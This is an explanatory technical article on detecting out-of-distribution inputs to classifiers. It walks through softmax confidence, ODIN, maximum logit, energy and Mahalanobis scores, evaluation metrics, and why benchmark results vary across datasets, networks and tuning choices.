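# Detecting out-of-distribution inputs by softmax confidence, and why the scores do not carry over between datasets

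## Softmax classifiers, unfamiliar inputs and detection thresholds

Out-of-distribution detection is the task of recognizing inputs that differ from a machine-learning model's training data. An image classifier trained on three kinds of animal will assign one of those three labels to any picture, even one of a car, so the label doesn't show whether the input is unfamiliar. The standard baseline for detecting such inputs is the maximum softmax probability (MSP), the probability of the top class, which the classifier already computes. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) proposed this use of the MSP. The method treats inputs with a high MSP as familiar and flags those with a low MSP as possibly out-of-distribution.

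MSP can rank most familiar inputs above most unfamiliar ones and still overstate how often the classifier is right. This is poor calibration, a mismatch between stated confidence and actual accuracy. Separately, a score of 0.9 may not mean the same thing on two different datasets.

Confident errors do damage because no one checks them. In an example from Hendrycks and Gimpel, a diagnostic model classifies difficult cases with high confidence when it should flag them for a doctor. *From Misclassifications to Outliers* (Li, Sha and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of fire and smoke detection, where a missed fire endangers people and repeated false alarms over fog or steam make users lose trust in the system.

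### From logits to probabilities

Take a classifier that sorts photos from a wildlife camera into fox, deer and hare. For each photo, the last layer of the network produces one raw number per class, the logit. Logits may be negative and need not add up to anything. The softmax function turns them into probabilities by raising the constant e to the power of each logit and dividing by the total. For K classes with logits z₁ to z_K, the probability of class i is

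p_i = exp(z_i) / (exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + … + exp(z_K)).

Suppose one photo gives logits of 3 for fox, 1 for deer and 0 for hare. The exponentials are 20.086, 2.718 and 1.000, which sum to 23.804. Dividing each by the sum gives probabilities of 0.844 for fox, 0.114 for deer and 0.042 for hare. The classifier predicts fox, with a maximum softmax probability (MSP) of 0.844.

The exponential makes the MSP very sensitive to small changes in the logits. If the fox logit rises from 3 to 4 while the others stay the same, the MSP rises to 0.936, and the combined probability of deer and hare falls by more than half. Hendrycks and Gimpel attribute many overconfident predictions to this sensitivity.

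Softmax also discards the overall level of the logits. Subtracting 10 from all three logits gives −7, −9 and −10 but leaves the probabilities unchanged, because only the differences between logits count. A photo with weak evidence for every animal can therefore get the same 0.844 as a photo with strong evidence for a fox. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, makes the general point that softmax probabilities are relative scores among the known classes and need not measure whether the input belongs to any of them. The three probabilities must sum to one whatever is in the picture, with no fourth entry for "none of these", so the largest can never fall below one third.

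### Familiar sources and three kinds of shift

An input is in-distribution (ID) if it comes from the same source as the training data, and out-of-distribution (OOD) if it comes from a different one. Researchers disagree about what counts as the same source. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Valdenegro-Toro, 2026), a set of university lecture notes, includes breed, pose, background and lighting in the distribution, so for a classifier of cats and dogs, a dog of a breed missing from the training photos is OOD. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang et al., 2023), a widely used benchmark, defines the distribution by class instead. Under this definition, a car is OOD for an animal classifier, but a blurry dog is ID because the classifier should still label it "dog".

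Much of the disagreement clears up once one asks what exactly has changed. Write x for the photo and y for its correct label.

When rain on the camera's lens blurs its pictures for a week, the photos look different, but the correct label for a fox is still "fox". This is covariate shift, in which the distribution of inputs, P(x), changes while the correct label for any given input, P(y|x), does not. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of a vision model trained on daytime images and then used at night. The classifier may or may not label such inputs correctly, but the correct label is one of its classes.

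If a badger then walks past, the classifier has no badger class, so any label it picks is wrong. Semantic shift is the appearance of inputs that belong to none of the known classes. Such inputs are harder to detect when little else about them is new. A badger photographed by the same camera in the same wood is a "near" case because only the animal differs from the training photos, whereas a scanned page of handwriting is a "far" case. *COOkeD* (2025) describes far-OOD datasets as adding a large covariate shift to the semantic shift, which makes them easier to tell apart from ID data.

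In autumn, deer become more common and appear in 80% of the photos. This is label shift, in which the class frequencies P(y) change but the appearance of each class, P(x|y), stays the same. A detector that examines photos one at a time cannot detect the shift because no individual photo is unusual. The shift can still change the classifier's error rate. If the classifier is right on 95% of foxes and hares but only 80% of deer, its accuracy is 90% when the three species are equally common and 83% when deer make up 80% of the photos.

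A new camera in a new forest may well bring all three changes at once. Papers also differ in how they use these terms. The survey *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) uses "semantic (label) shift" for the arrival of new classes, while Zhao uses "semantic shift" for a change in some hidden nuisance factor or instruction. Readers who compare papers therefore have to check how each one defines its terms.

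Whether a detector should flag the blurred fox depends on what the classifier is for. Most benchmarks are designed on the assumption that it should not, and test only for new classes. Yang and colleagues explain that people usually expect a classifier to still recognize known classes in altered images, and that only a new class makes a correct answer impossible. They allow exceptions for high-risk uses such as medical imaging, where a hospital may prefer a model that rejects any image unlike its training data. Below, OOD keeps its broad sense of "from another source", although most published detection figures concern new classes.

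### Detecting errors and detecting unfamiliar inputs

A low score might be used to detect either the classifier's mistakes or inputs from another source. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes these tasks by the label used to grade the detector. A "failure label" records whether the classifier's prediction was wrong, while an "outlier label" records whether the input came from another source, regardless of whether the prediction was correct.

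On the wildlife camera, the badger is both an outlier and a certain failure. A sharp, ordinary photo of a hare that the classifier calls a fox is a failure but not an outlier, so a test based on the outlier label rewards a detector for accepting the mistake. A blurred deer that the classifier names correctly is not a failure but is arguably an outlier. Jaeger and colleagues regard the outlier label as a poor guide here, because people can disagree about how much blur makes an image an outlier, but not about whether the prediction is wrong.

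They conclude that anyone whose stated purpose is to catch a classifier's errors should grade detectors on how well they find those errors. This seems right for that purpose, and they exempt anomaly detection, where there may be no classifier to make errors. But a user may also want to know that the camera has been pointed at a different wood, even if the labels are still correct. Hendrycks and Gimpel make a similar allowance for unfamiliar inputs that do not much confuse the network.

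A training method can improve OOD detection while making it harder to tell which predictions on ID inputs are wrong. Li and colleagues trained the same image network twice on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photos in 100 classes, once normally and once with CutMix, a technique that pastes patches of training images into one another. CutMix slightly raised accuracy and improved the detection of handwritten digits as OOD inputs. But it also raised the error rate on CIFAR-100 among the more confident predictions, as ranked by MSP. They propose using two scores, each with its own threshold, one to decide whether an input is ID and the other to decide whether to trust the predicted label. MSP is often used for both.

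### From a score to a decision

The detector accepts an input if its score is at or above a threshold and flags it otherwise. Here a higher score always means a more familiar input. Valdenegro-Toro notes that some methods give higher scores to stranger inputs, and changing the sign of those scores makes them follow the same convention. Raising the threshold catches more OOD inputs but also wrongly flags more in-distribution ones.

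Ten photos are enough to show the usual measures at work. Five come from the classifier's usual source and show known animals, and five show badgers. In order of MSP:

| Score | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.91 | 0.84 | 0.71 | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.49 | 0.40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source | ID | ID | OOD | ID | ID | OOD | ID | OOD | OOD | OOD |

With a threshold of 0.80, the detector flags four of the five badgers and lets through the one at 0.93. It also flags the ordinary photo at 0.62. The false-alarm rate is the share of ordinary inputs that a detector wrongly flags, here one in five, or 20%.

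That figure applies to one threshold, while the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) covers all of them. The curve plots the share of ID inputs accepted against the share of OOD inputs accepted as the threshold moves, and the area beneath it equals the chance that a random ID input scores higher than a random OOD input. The list contains 25 such pairs. The badger at 0.93 scores higher than three ordinary photos and the badger at 0.71 scores higher than one, which leaves 21 pairs in the right order and an AUROC of 84%. Guessing would give 50%. The AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so a good one is evidence about ranking but not about calibration. Halving every score in the list would leave the AUROC at 84%, although a photo that had a confidence of 0.96 would now have 0.48.

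It also does not determine where a user should put the threshold. FPR95, the false positive rate at a 95% true positive rate, does use a specific threshold. It is the share of OOD inputs accepted when the threshold is set to accept 95% of ID inputs. With only five ID photos, accepting at least 95% means accepting all of them, so the threshold drops to 0.62. Two badgers are then accepted as well, and FPR95 is 40%. On a larger sample, the false-alarm rate (the share of ID inputs rejected) at the 95% threshold would be 5% by construction.

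The detector that best ranks anomalous inputs above normal ones may not be the best at a particular threshold. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for reinforcement learning (systems that learn by trial and error), compared detectors by AUROC, by false alarms at a fixed detection rate, and by how long they took to raise the alarm. The same few detectors did best on all three measures when the anomalies were simple. On harder anomalies the results differed between measures, and some detectors that separated normal from anomalous scores well were slow to cross their alarm threshold.

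The remaining common measure, AUPR, is the area under the precision-recall curve. If the aim is to find the badgers, precision is the share of flagged photos that are badgers, and recall is the share of badgers that are flagged. Flagging photos from the lowest score up gives a precision of 1 at each of the first three badgers, 4/5 at the fourth and 5/8 at the fifth. Averaging these five values, a common way to compute the area, gives 88.5%.

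Unlike AUROC, AUPR depends on how common the badgers are. If each ordinary photo in the list occurs ten times, there are 50 of them to five badgers. The AUROC is still 84% and the FPR95 still 40%, but the AUPR for badgers falls to about 69%. The threshold of 0.80 now flags 14 photos, ten of them false alarms. *What Information Matters?* (2026) warns that AUROC can look too optimistic in this situation, when OOD inputs are rare. A random detector's AUPR also falls, from about 50% on the original list to about 9% on the longer one, so AUPR figures from tests with different proportions of OOD inputs are not directly comparable.

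### Which group is "positive"

Terms like "true positive" presuppose a choice of which group is the positive one, and papers choose differently. *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* (2026) treats ID inputs as positive, which gives the definition of FPR95 above. *MorphSNN* (2026) has it the other way round, so that FPR95 is the share of ID inputs wrongly flagged when the detector catches 95% of OOD inputs. On the toy list that means flagging all five badgers, the one at 0.93 included, and three of the five ordinary photos go with them. The same ten scores then have these values:

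| Measure | ID positive | OOD positive |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 84% | 84% |
| AUPR | 85.3% | 88.5% |
| FPR95 | 40% | 60% |

Only AUROC stays the same when the positive class switches between ID and OOD. *OpenOOD* (2022) took ID as positive, but Zhang and colleagues switched to OOD in version 1.5 of the benchmark. Some papers, such as *DCV-ROOD Evaluation Framework* (2025), avoid the ambiguity by reporting the share of OOD inputs caught at a 5% false-alarm rate, which equals 100% minus FPR95 with ID as positive.

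From here on, ID is the positive class, both for consistency and for a practical reason. With this choice, FPR95 uses the threshold that accepts 95% of ID inputs, which a user can find before deployment from ordinary data alone. Finding a threshold that catches 95% of OOD inputs would require a sample of OOD inputs, which nobody can list in advance.

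## Maximum softmax probability and the scores that followed it

Hendrycks and Gimpel's method works with any classifier that ends in a softmax, and it needs no further training or examples of unfamiliar inputs. To decide what counts as a low MSP, the user first runs the classifier on familiar inputs that were not used in training and records their scores. A new input that scores well below these is suspect, either because its predicted label is probably wrong or because it comes from another source.

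In their experiments, they set no threshold and measured only how well the MSP ranks inputs. They tested it on OOD inputs by pooling a classifier's ordinary test set with inputs from another dataset and computing the AUROC. They also tested how well it separates right from wrong predictions within the ordinary test set. The AUROC for detecting wrong predictions was 97% on MNIST (handwritten digits), 93% on CIFAR-10 (small color photos in ten classes), and 87% on the harder CIFAR-100.

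### Results in vision, text and speech

The OOD tests covered several kinds of data. A selection of the results:

| Training data | OOD inputs | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photos | Photos of scenes (SUN) | 95% |
| CIFAR-100 photos | Photos of scenes (SUN) | 91% |
| CIFAR-100 photos | Random noise | 88% |
| MNIST digits | Other handwritten characters | 96% |
| MNIST digits | Random noise | 90% |
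| Movie reviews | Product reviews | 95% |
| 15 newsgroups | 5 other newsgroups | 75% |
| Newswire text | Tweets | 80% |
| Newswire text | Weblogs | 61% |

The newswire system labels each word with its part of speech, so the test measured how well the MSP could tell words in *Wall Street Journal* articles from words in tweets or blog posts. The MSP did little better than guessing on blog posts. Hendrycks and Gimpel attribute this to blog posts being closer in style to newswire than tweets are.

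Similarity to the training data doesn't explain all the results in the table. Random noise looks nothing like a photo or a digit, but the MSP was worse at separating noise from CIFAR-100 than at separating real scenes from it. On MNIST, noise was harder to detect than handwritten characters, which look much more like digits.

The speech experiments suggest that the MSP falls when an input confuses the classifier, but may hardly change when the input is merely new. One system, a recurrent network, recognized the sounds in recorded English sentences. Mixing in background noise from places such as airports and restaurants more than doubled its errors, and the MSP separated noisy recordings from clean ones with an AUROC of 98% to 100%. A second system used a simpler network, whose error rate on short slices of sound rose only from 29.7% in the clean test recordings to 30.4% in the distorted ones.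 For this system, the MSP separated clean from distorted speech much less well, with an AUROC of 68% for restaurant noise and 70% for car noise. The two systems differ in design, so this is not a controlled comparison.

For the second system they also trained a separate detector, which they called an abnormality module. They added a decoder, which tries to reconstruct the input, to the classifier and trained the two together. They then froze those layers and trained a few more to tell clean training examples from ones with artificial noise added. Averaged over eight kinds of background noise and a set of Chinese recordings, the module reached an AUROC of 97%, against 80% for the MSP. The artificial noise was of a different kind from the noise in the test, so the module had learned something more general than the sound of its training examples. However, it was trained on examples of abnormal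 inputs, which the MSP does not use.

Hendrycks and Gimpel warned against reading the probability on its own. Their digit classifier gave random noise an average MSP of 91%, yet the AUROC for separating noise from real digits was 90%, because the digits usually scored even higher. An MSP of 91% is therefore a poor estimate of how likely the classifier is to be right, but it can still be a low score for that classifier.

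### What the maximum softmax probability discards

Suppose the wildlife camera takes two photos. One gives logits of 10 for fox, 8 for deer and 0 for hare, and the other gives 2, 0 and −8. The gaps between the logits are the same in both, so both photos have the same MSP:

1 / (1 + e⁻² + e⁻¹⁰) ≈ 0.88.

The two photos have maximum logits of 10 and 2. If familiar photos tend to produce large logits, this difference is evidence about which photo is unfamiliar, but no MSP threshold can use it.

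Real networks show such differences. *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (Liu, Owens and colleagues, 2020) compares a CIFAR-10 photo with a picture of a house number from another dataset, SVHN. A CIFAR-10 classifier gave them MSPs of 1.0 and 0.99, but their values were 11.19 and 7.11 on a score that keeps the level of the logits. This single pair was chosen as an illustration, so it shows only that the effect occurs.

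A low MSP is also ambiguous. Logits of 10, 10 and 0 give an MSP of 0.50, and so do logits of 0.7, 0 and 0. The first set indicates strong evidence for two animals at once, as a photo of a fox beside a deer might produce, while the second indicates almost no evidence for any class. Whether any such score measures unfamiliarity rather than doubt about the label is a separate question.

### ODIN

Liang, Li and Srikant (2017), in *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, kept the softmax and changed what goes into it. Their method, ODIN, divides every logit by a number T, the temperature. For logits z₁ to z_K, the probability of class i becomes

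S_i(x; T) = exp(z_i / T) / (exp(z₁ / T) + … + exp(z_K / T)).

It also alters the image slightly before scoring it. Writing S for the probability of the top class, the altered image is

x̃ = x − ε · sign(−∇ₓ log S(x; T)).

ODIN runs the image through the network once, computes how S would respond to a small change in each pixel, and moves every pixel by a small amount ε in the direction that raises S. It then runs the altered image through the network, and the top probability from this second pass is the ODIN score.

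The temperatures are far higher than those that people use to calibrate confidence, as *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) points out. With T = 1,000, logits of 10, 8 and 0 give a top probability of 0.3347, barely above one third. As a confidence, this is useless. But the temperature also changes the order in which images rank, and Liang and colleagues explain why with an approximation for large T:

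S ≈ 1 / (K − (K − 1)(U₁/T − U₂/2T²)).

U₁ is the average gap between the top logit and the others, and U₂ is the average of the squared gaps. The score rises with U₁ and falls with U₂. In the experiments, familiar images tended to have a larger U₁, which helps detection, but they also had a larger U₂ than unfamiliar images with the same U₁, which hurts it. The U₂ term shrinks with the square of the temperature T, so at a high temperature it becomes negligible and the score ranks images by U₁.

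Their example is a photo of a dog, for which the logit for "cat" is slightly below the logit for "dog" and those for "car" and "truck" are far below. An unfamiliar image may instead have one fairly large logit and several smaller ones of similar size. With three classes, the dog photo might have logits of 10, 8 and 0, and the unfamiliar image 5, 2 and 2. The MSP is higher for the unfamiliar image, at 0.91 against 0.88, because the dog photo's top two logits are close together. At T = 1,000, the dog photo has the higher score, at 0.3347 against 0.3340.

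A large temperature T recovers only the gaps between logits, not the absolute values that the softmax removes. Logits of 10, 8 and 0 get the same score as logits of 2, 0 and −8 at every temperature. The survey's description of a large T as transforming the score back to the logit space therefore holds only for the gaps.

To a first approximation, the change to the pixels raises log S by ε times the sum of the absolute values of its gradient's entries. Liang and colleagues found that this sum tends to be larger for familiar images than for unfamiliar ones with the same softmax score, so the change raises the familiar images' scores more. If ε is too large, the approximation fails and detection gets worse.

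ODIN's reported improvements over the MSP were large. For a network trained on CIFAR-10 and tested against cropped images from TinyImageNet, a collection with 200 classes, FPR95 fell from 34.7% with the MSP to 4.3% with ODIN. A harder test used a network trained on 80 of the 100 classes in CIFAR-100, with the other 20 as OOD inputs, so that the familiar and unfamiliar images came from one collection. There, FPR95 fell only from 84.1% to 81.1%. For the same network tested against the cropped TinyImageNet images, it fell from 72.9% to 22.7%. Much of ODIN's advantage in these tests therefore came from images that differ from the training data in more than their class.

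### Maximum logit and energy

A more direct remedy is to leave out the softmax. Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2019), in *Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings*, used the largest logit itself as the score:

s(x) = max_i z_i.

The argument for the maximum logit concerns classifiers with many similar classes. ImageNet, a standard collection of photos, has 1,000 classes, some of which look much alike. When an ordinary photo's exact class is hard to determine, a classifier may divide its probability among several similar classes, which gives the photo a low MSP. With logits of 10, 10 and 0, the MSP is 0.50 but the maximum logit is still 10, so a detector that uses the maximum logit accepts the photo as familiar even though the top two classes are equally probable.

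This predicts a larger gain with many classes than with few, and their results agree. On CIFAR-10, replacing the MSP with the maximum logit raised the average AUROC only from 90.08% to 90.22%. For a network trained on ImageNet, the AUROC rose from 80% to 87% against images of textures and from 79% to 83% against photos of places. Against one kind of random noise, it fell from 89% to 79%.

Averages can make the improvement look more useful than it is. When Hendrycks and colleagues trained the network on Places365, a collection of 365 kinds of scene, the average AUROC rose from 76.0% to 85.8%. Much of that gain came from computer-generated blobs, on which the AUROC rose from 72% to 98%. On photos of 69 other kinds of scene, the test closest to the inputs such a classifier would get in use, it rose from 61% to 64%.

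The maximum logit also works for classifiers that can give one photo several labels, such as "dog" and "bicycle". The MSP does not naturally apply to these classifiers because their class probabilities need not sum to one. Applying a softmax to such a network anyway lowered AUROC by 19.6 points on MS-COCO, a collection of photos with several objects each.

The energy score of Liu and colleagues uses all the logits and keeps their overall level. At a temperature of 1, the energy is

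E(x) = −log(exp(z₁) + … + exp(z_K)).

Unfamiliar inputs should have high energy, so the detector uses −E(x) as its score. For logits of 10, 8 and 0, −E is 10.13, and for 2, 0 and −8 it is 2.13. The score exceeds the maximum logit by at most log K, which is about 6.9 for 1,000 classes. When one logit is much larger than the others, the score and the maximum logit are almost equal.

The energy also gives a compact account of what is wrong with the MSP. Taking the logarithm of the softmax formula gives

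log MSP = max_i z_i − (−E(x)).

Liu and colleagues observed that the maximum logit and the negative energy both tend to be higher for familiar images. The logarithm of the MSP is the maximum logit minus the negative energy, so much of the difference between familiar and unfamiliar images cancels. In the two examples, 10 − 10.13 and 2 − 2.13 both equal −0.13.

"Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection" also argues that energy is aligned with the probability density of the inputs, so that inputs with low energy are the ones likely to occur in the training data. In an energy-based model, the density of x is proportional to exp(−E(x)), and the paper shows that training a classifier tends to lower the energy of the correct class for each training image. But the training loss doesn't directly require familiar images to have low energy, because adding the same number to every logit for an image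 changes its energy without changing its softmax probabilities or its loss. Trained networks often give familiar images low energy anyway, and the score depends on this.

On a network trained on CIFAR-10 and tested against six OOD datasets, the energy score lowered the average FPR95 from 51.0% to 33.0% compared with the MSP, but raised the average AUROC only from 90.9% to 91.9%. On SVHN, FPR95 improved from 48.5% to 35.6%, but AUROC got worse, falling from 91.9% to 91.0%. So energy accepted fewer SVHN images than the MSP at the threshold that accepts 95% of CIFAR-10 images, but more at some other thresholds. Anyone who plans to accept only the top 70% of familiar images, for example, would need to compare the two scores at that threshold.

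The table gives the values of these scores for the examples above. The ODIN column leaves out the change to the pixels.

| Logits | MSP | ODIN, T = 1,000 | Maximum logit | Negative energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 8, 0 | 0.88 | 0.3347 | 10 | 10.13 |
| 2, 0, −8 | 0.88 | 0.3347 | 2 | 2.13 |
| 10, 10, 0 | 0.50 | 0.3344 | 10 | 10.69 |
| 5, 2, 2 | 0.91 | 0.3340 | 5 | 5.09 |

Logits of 10, 10 and 0 have the lowest MSP and the highest negative energy. The photo is probably familiar, but its label is quite possibly wrong, so which score is better depends on whether the user wants to find unfamiliar inputs or mistakes. *VOLTA* (2026), a paper on calibration, cites an earlier finding that many methods that beat the MSP at detecting OOD inputs are worse than it at telling right from wrong predictions on familiar inputs.

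### Mahalanobis distance

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, measured how far an input lies from the training data inside the network. Just before the last layer, the network represents each image as a list of numbers, its features. Lee and colleagues' method computes the average feature list μ_c for each class c and a single covariance matrix Σ, which describes how features spread around their class averages. The score for an image with features f(x) is

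M(x) = max_c −(f(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f(x) − μ_c).

This score is the negative squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class. Unlike ordinary distance, Mahalanobis distance accounts for how much the features usually vary in each direction. Suppose there are only two features, the average fox is at (0, 0), and the features vary independently with variances of 4 and 1. A photo at (4, 0) has a squared Mahalanobis distance of 16/4 = 4, while a photo at (0, 4) has 16/1 = 16. Both are four units from the average fox, but the second is much more unusual because foxes rarely vary that much along the second feature.

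The choice of Mahalanobis distance comes from assuming that the features of each class follow a Gaussian distribution and that all classes share one covariance matrix. Under this assumption, the class probabilities given the features have exactly the form of a softmax. Lee and colleagues inferred that the features of a softmax classifier might therefore be Gaussian. This does not necessarily follow, since other distributions can also lead to a softmax, but they offered some evidence by showing that assigning each test image to the nearest class by Mahalanobis distance was about as accurate as using the softmax.

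Their full method has two more parts. It changes the pixels slightly to raise the score, much as ODIN does, and it computes a distance at several layers of the network and adds the results with a separate weight for each layer. These parts matter a good deal. For a network trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on SVHN, the results were:

| Score | FPR95 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | 67.5% | 89.9% |
| ODIN | 13.5% | 96.7% |
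| Mahalanobis, last features only | 45.5% | 93.9% |
| Mahalanobis, full method | 3.6% | 99.1% |

The plain distance beat the MSP but not ODIN. The full method beat both, with its layer weights and the size of the pixel change chosen using SVHN images.

### Sixteen pairs of datasets

Each of these papers reported improvements over the MSP, but on its own choice of networks and datasets. In *No True State-of-the-Art?*, Tajwar, Kumar and colleagues (2021) ran the same tests on the MSP, ODIN and the Mahalanobis score. They trained one type of image network on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN and paired these with seven OOD datasets, which gave 16 usable combinations. No method had access to OOD images in the main comparison, so ODIN used a fixed temperature of 1,000 and left the pixels unchanged, and the Mahalanobis score used only the last features.

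ODIN and the Mahalanobis score each had a higher AUROC than the MSP on 14 of the 16 pairs, but the average AUROC over all the pairs was 88.4% for the MSP, 88.5% for ODIN and 89.9% for the Mahalanobis score. ODIN's gains were usually small, and it lost to the MSP by almost seven points (67.6% against 74.3%) with CIFAR-10 as the familiar dataset and photos of celebrities' faces as the unfamiliar one.

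Swapping the training dataset and the unfamiliar dataset can change which score performs better. When a network was trained on CIFAR-10 and the unfamiliar images came from CIFAR-100, the Mahalanobis score reached 89.7% and the MSP 86.7%. With the datasets swapped, the MSP reached 78.1% and the Mahalanobis score 75.3%.

Two artificial datasets of points on a plane show how this can happen. In one, Tajwar and colleagues placed two familiar classes around (−10, −10) and (−2, −2) and the unfamiliar points around (6.5, 6.5). The classifier draws a line between the two classes, and its confidence grows with distance from that line. The unfamiliar points lie on the same side as the second class but farther out, so each gets a higher MSP than any familiar point. The MSP therefore has an AUROC of 0%, while a score based on the distance to the nearest training point reaches 100%.

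In the other dataset, the unfamiliar points lie around (0, 0), between the two classes and close to the line. The MSP is low there, and its AUROC is 100%. Most of the familiar points are spread around two wide rings, but a few training points of one class lie close to the unfamiliar ones. The unfamiliar points therefore look ordinary by nearest-point distance, which has an AUROC of 32.5%. A classifier labels the familiar points perfectly in both datasets, so its accuracy doesn't indicate which score will work.

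The MSP measures something like closeness to a boundary between classes, and a distance score measures closeness to the training data. OOD inputs may be close to a boundary, far from the training data, or neither. A user who doesn't know where unfamiliar inputs will come from can't tell which score will detect them better.

The amount of training data also matters. When Tajwar and colleagues trained on a tenth of each dataset, the Mahalanobis score beat ODIN on 3 pairs, compared with 12 on the full data. They attribute this to the covariance matrix, which takes many examples to estimate well. The maximum logit gains almost nothing on CIFAR-10 but several points on ImageNet, which suggests that the number and similarity of the classes also matter.

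### Newer networks and benchmarks

More recent tests show the same instability, and the best method can depend on the network as well as the dataset. In *Ranked Activation Shift for Post-Hoc Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Guglielmo and Masana (2026) tested energy and several later methods on the OpenOOD benchmark and on additional networks. The later methods modify the activations (the outputs of the layer before the logits) and then compute a score. SCALE multiplies all the activations by a factor that depends on how much of their total comes from the largest ones. ASH-S applies a similar factor but first sets the smaller activations to zero. Guglielmo and Masana's own method, RAS, sorts an image's activations and replaces each one with the average activation at the same rank across familiar images.

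All the networks in this table were trained on ImageNet. ResNet-50 is an older convolutional network, ConvNeXt-B is a newer one, and ViT-B/16 is a vision transformer.

| AUROC | ResNet-50 | ConvNeXt-B | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | 84.0% | 59.4% | 72.4% |
| ASH-S | 89.7% | 26.9% | 22.7% |
| SCALE | 90.4% | 65.2% | 68.6% |
| RAS | 86.6% | 84.9% | 81.5% |

SCALE has the best result on ResNet-50 but is 25 points worse on ConvNeXt-B. ASH-S falls far below 50% on both newer networks, so it usually gives the unfamiliar image the higher score. Guglielmo and Masana attribute these failures to negative activations. ResNet-50's activations are never negative, so the factor in SCALE and ASH-S always enlarges them. Many newer networks allow negative activations, which can make the sums used to compute the factor small or negative, and the methods then no longer work as intended.

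That explanation does not cover energy, which has no such factor and still drops to 59.4% on ConvNeXt-B. Training leaves the overall level of the logits free, which may be part of the reason, but these results don't test that. The comparison also leaves out the MSP, so it doesn't show whether energy still beats that baseline on these networks. It does show that an advantage on ResNet-50 is weak evidence of an advantage on a network with a different design.

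Even for one method and one classifier, performance varies with the OOD dataset. *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) reports that, with CIFAR-10 as the in-distribution dataset, an early method called OpenMax has an FPR95 of 23% on handwritten digits and 48% on CIFAR-100. The paper says that several existing baselines have "strong dataset-specific biases".

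The benchmarks are also limited because their training data are mostly varied collections of everyday photos. *Beyond the Class Subspace* (2026) reports that the MSP, ODIN, energy and distance scores all perform worse when the training images come from a single domain, such as medical scans or industrial inspection, which are among the areas where people would most want a working detector.

### Tuning on out-of-distribution examples

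The MSP, the maximum logit and energy have no constants to choose. ODIN needs a temperature and a value of ε, and the full Mahalanobis method needs ε and a weight for each layer. For ODIN, Liang and colleagues held out 1,000 images from each OOD dataset, tried 10 temperatures and 21 values of ε, and kept the combination with the lowest FPR95. They then reported results on the rest of that dataset. As *Generalized ODIN* (2020) notes, this means choosing ε separately for each OOD dataset. Lee and colleagues also tuned the Mahalanobis method on 1,000 images from each OOD dataset.

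The owner of the wildlife camera can't choose a different ε for each kind of unfamiliar input, because they have no samples of what may turn up next month, such as a badger, a feral cat or a plastic bag. Hendrycks and colleagues left ODIN out of their comparison because they considered such tuning too lenient.

Lee and colleagues tested what happens without OOD images. They tuned the methods on adversarial examples instead, familiar images with small computed changes that mislead the classifier. For a network trained on CIFAR-100 and tested on SVHN, FPR95 changed as follows:

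| Score | Tuned on SVHN images | Tuned on adversarial examples |
|---|---|---|
| MSP (no tuning) | 79.7% | 79.7% |
| ODIN | 37.3% | 87.8% |
| Mahalanobis, full method | 8.1% | 58.1% |

ODIN went from far better than the MSP to worse. The Mahalanobis score still beat the MSP, but by much less than before. This is one of the most severe cases in the results, and for several other pairs the Mahalanobis score's performance hardly changed.

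Tajwar and colleagues found ODIN very sensitive to ε, although Liang and colleagues had reported that the choice of OOD images for tuning seemed unimportant. For CIFAR-100 against SVHN, the best ε with the full training set gave very poor results with a tenth of it, and vice versa. When Tajwar and colleagues tuned on each OOD dataset, ODIN's AUROC on this pair rose from 81.2% to 96.2%. Across all 16 pairs, this tuning raised ODIN's average advantage over the MSP from 0.1 to 2.4 points, and the Mahalanobis score's from 1.5 to 3.7. Most of the measured improvement over the MSP therefore depended on tuning with OOD data that a user would not normally have.

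*Dataset Identity, Not Novelty* (Lee and Kang, 2026) shows that choosing a detector's constants on separate images from those in the final test, the usual defense of tuning, is not enough. The detector may learn to recognize the particular OOD dataset, for example by its typical colors or subjects, and this works just as well on images from that dataset that it has not seen. The paper therefore compares two procedures. In one, the detector learns from half of an OOD dataset and is tested on the other half. In the other, it learns from the remaining OOD datasets and is tested on the same images, which now come from a new source.

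They applied both procedures to detectors with more and more freedom to fit the data, on 11 ImageNet networks and 6 kinds of CIFAR-100 network. As a starting point they used VarRatio, an untuned relative of the Mahalanobis score, which compares the distance to the nearest class with how much the distances to all the classes vary. The average AUROCs were:

| What the detector fits | ImageNet, same source | ImageNet, new source | CIFAR-100, same source | CIFAR-100, new source |
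|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (VarRatio) | 89.1% | 89.1% | 80.8% | 80.8% |
| One constant | 89.9% | 89.4% | 82.3% | 80.8% |
| 13 weights on summary scores | 92.1% | 90.2% | 85.2% | 80.4% |
| A weight for every feature | 98.9% | 91.7% | 94.5% | 74.7% |

On CIFAR-100, the detector with a weight for every feature is almost 14 points better than the untuned score under the usual procedure, but 6 points worse on a new source of OOD examples. On ImageNet, its advantage falls from nearly 10 points to about 2.5 on a new source, so learning from OOD examples can still help there.

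The number of parameters was not the main cause. When Lee and Kang gave a detector many more parameters but the same 13 summary scores, its result on new sources barely changed. The raw features show which class is nearest, so a detector can use them to recognize a dataset whose images resemble particular classes. The summary scores describe the whole set of distances without identifying the nearest class.

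In their test, tuning a single constant did not inflate results on either benchmark when it followed OpenOOD's common practice of choosing constants on one set-aside OOD dataset and reporting results on others.

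## Uncertainty about the label and unfamiliarity of the input

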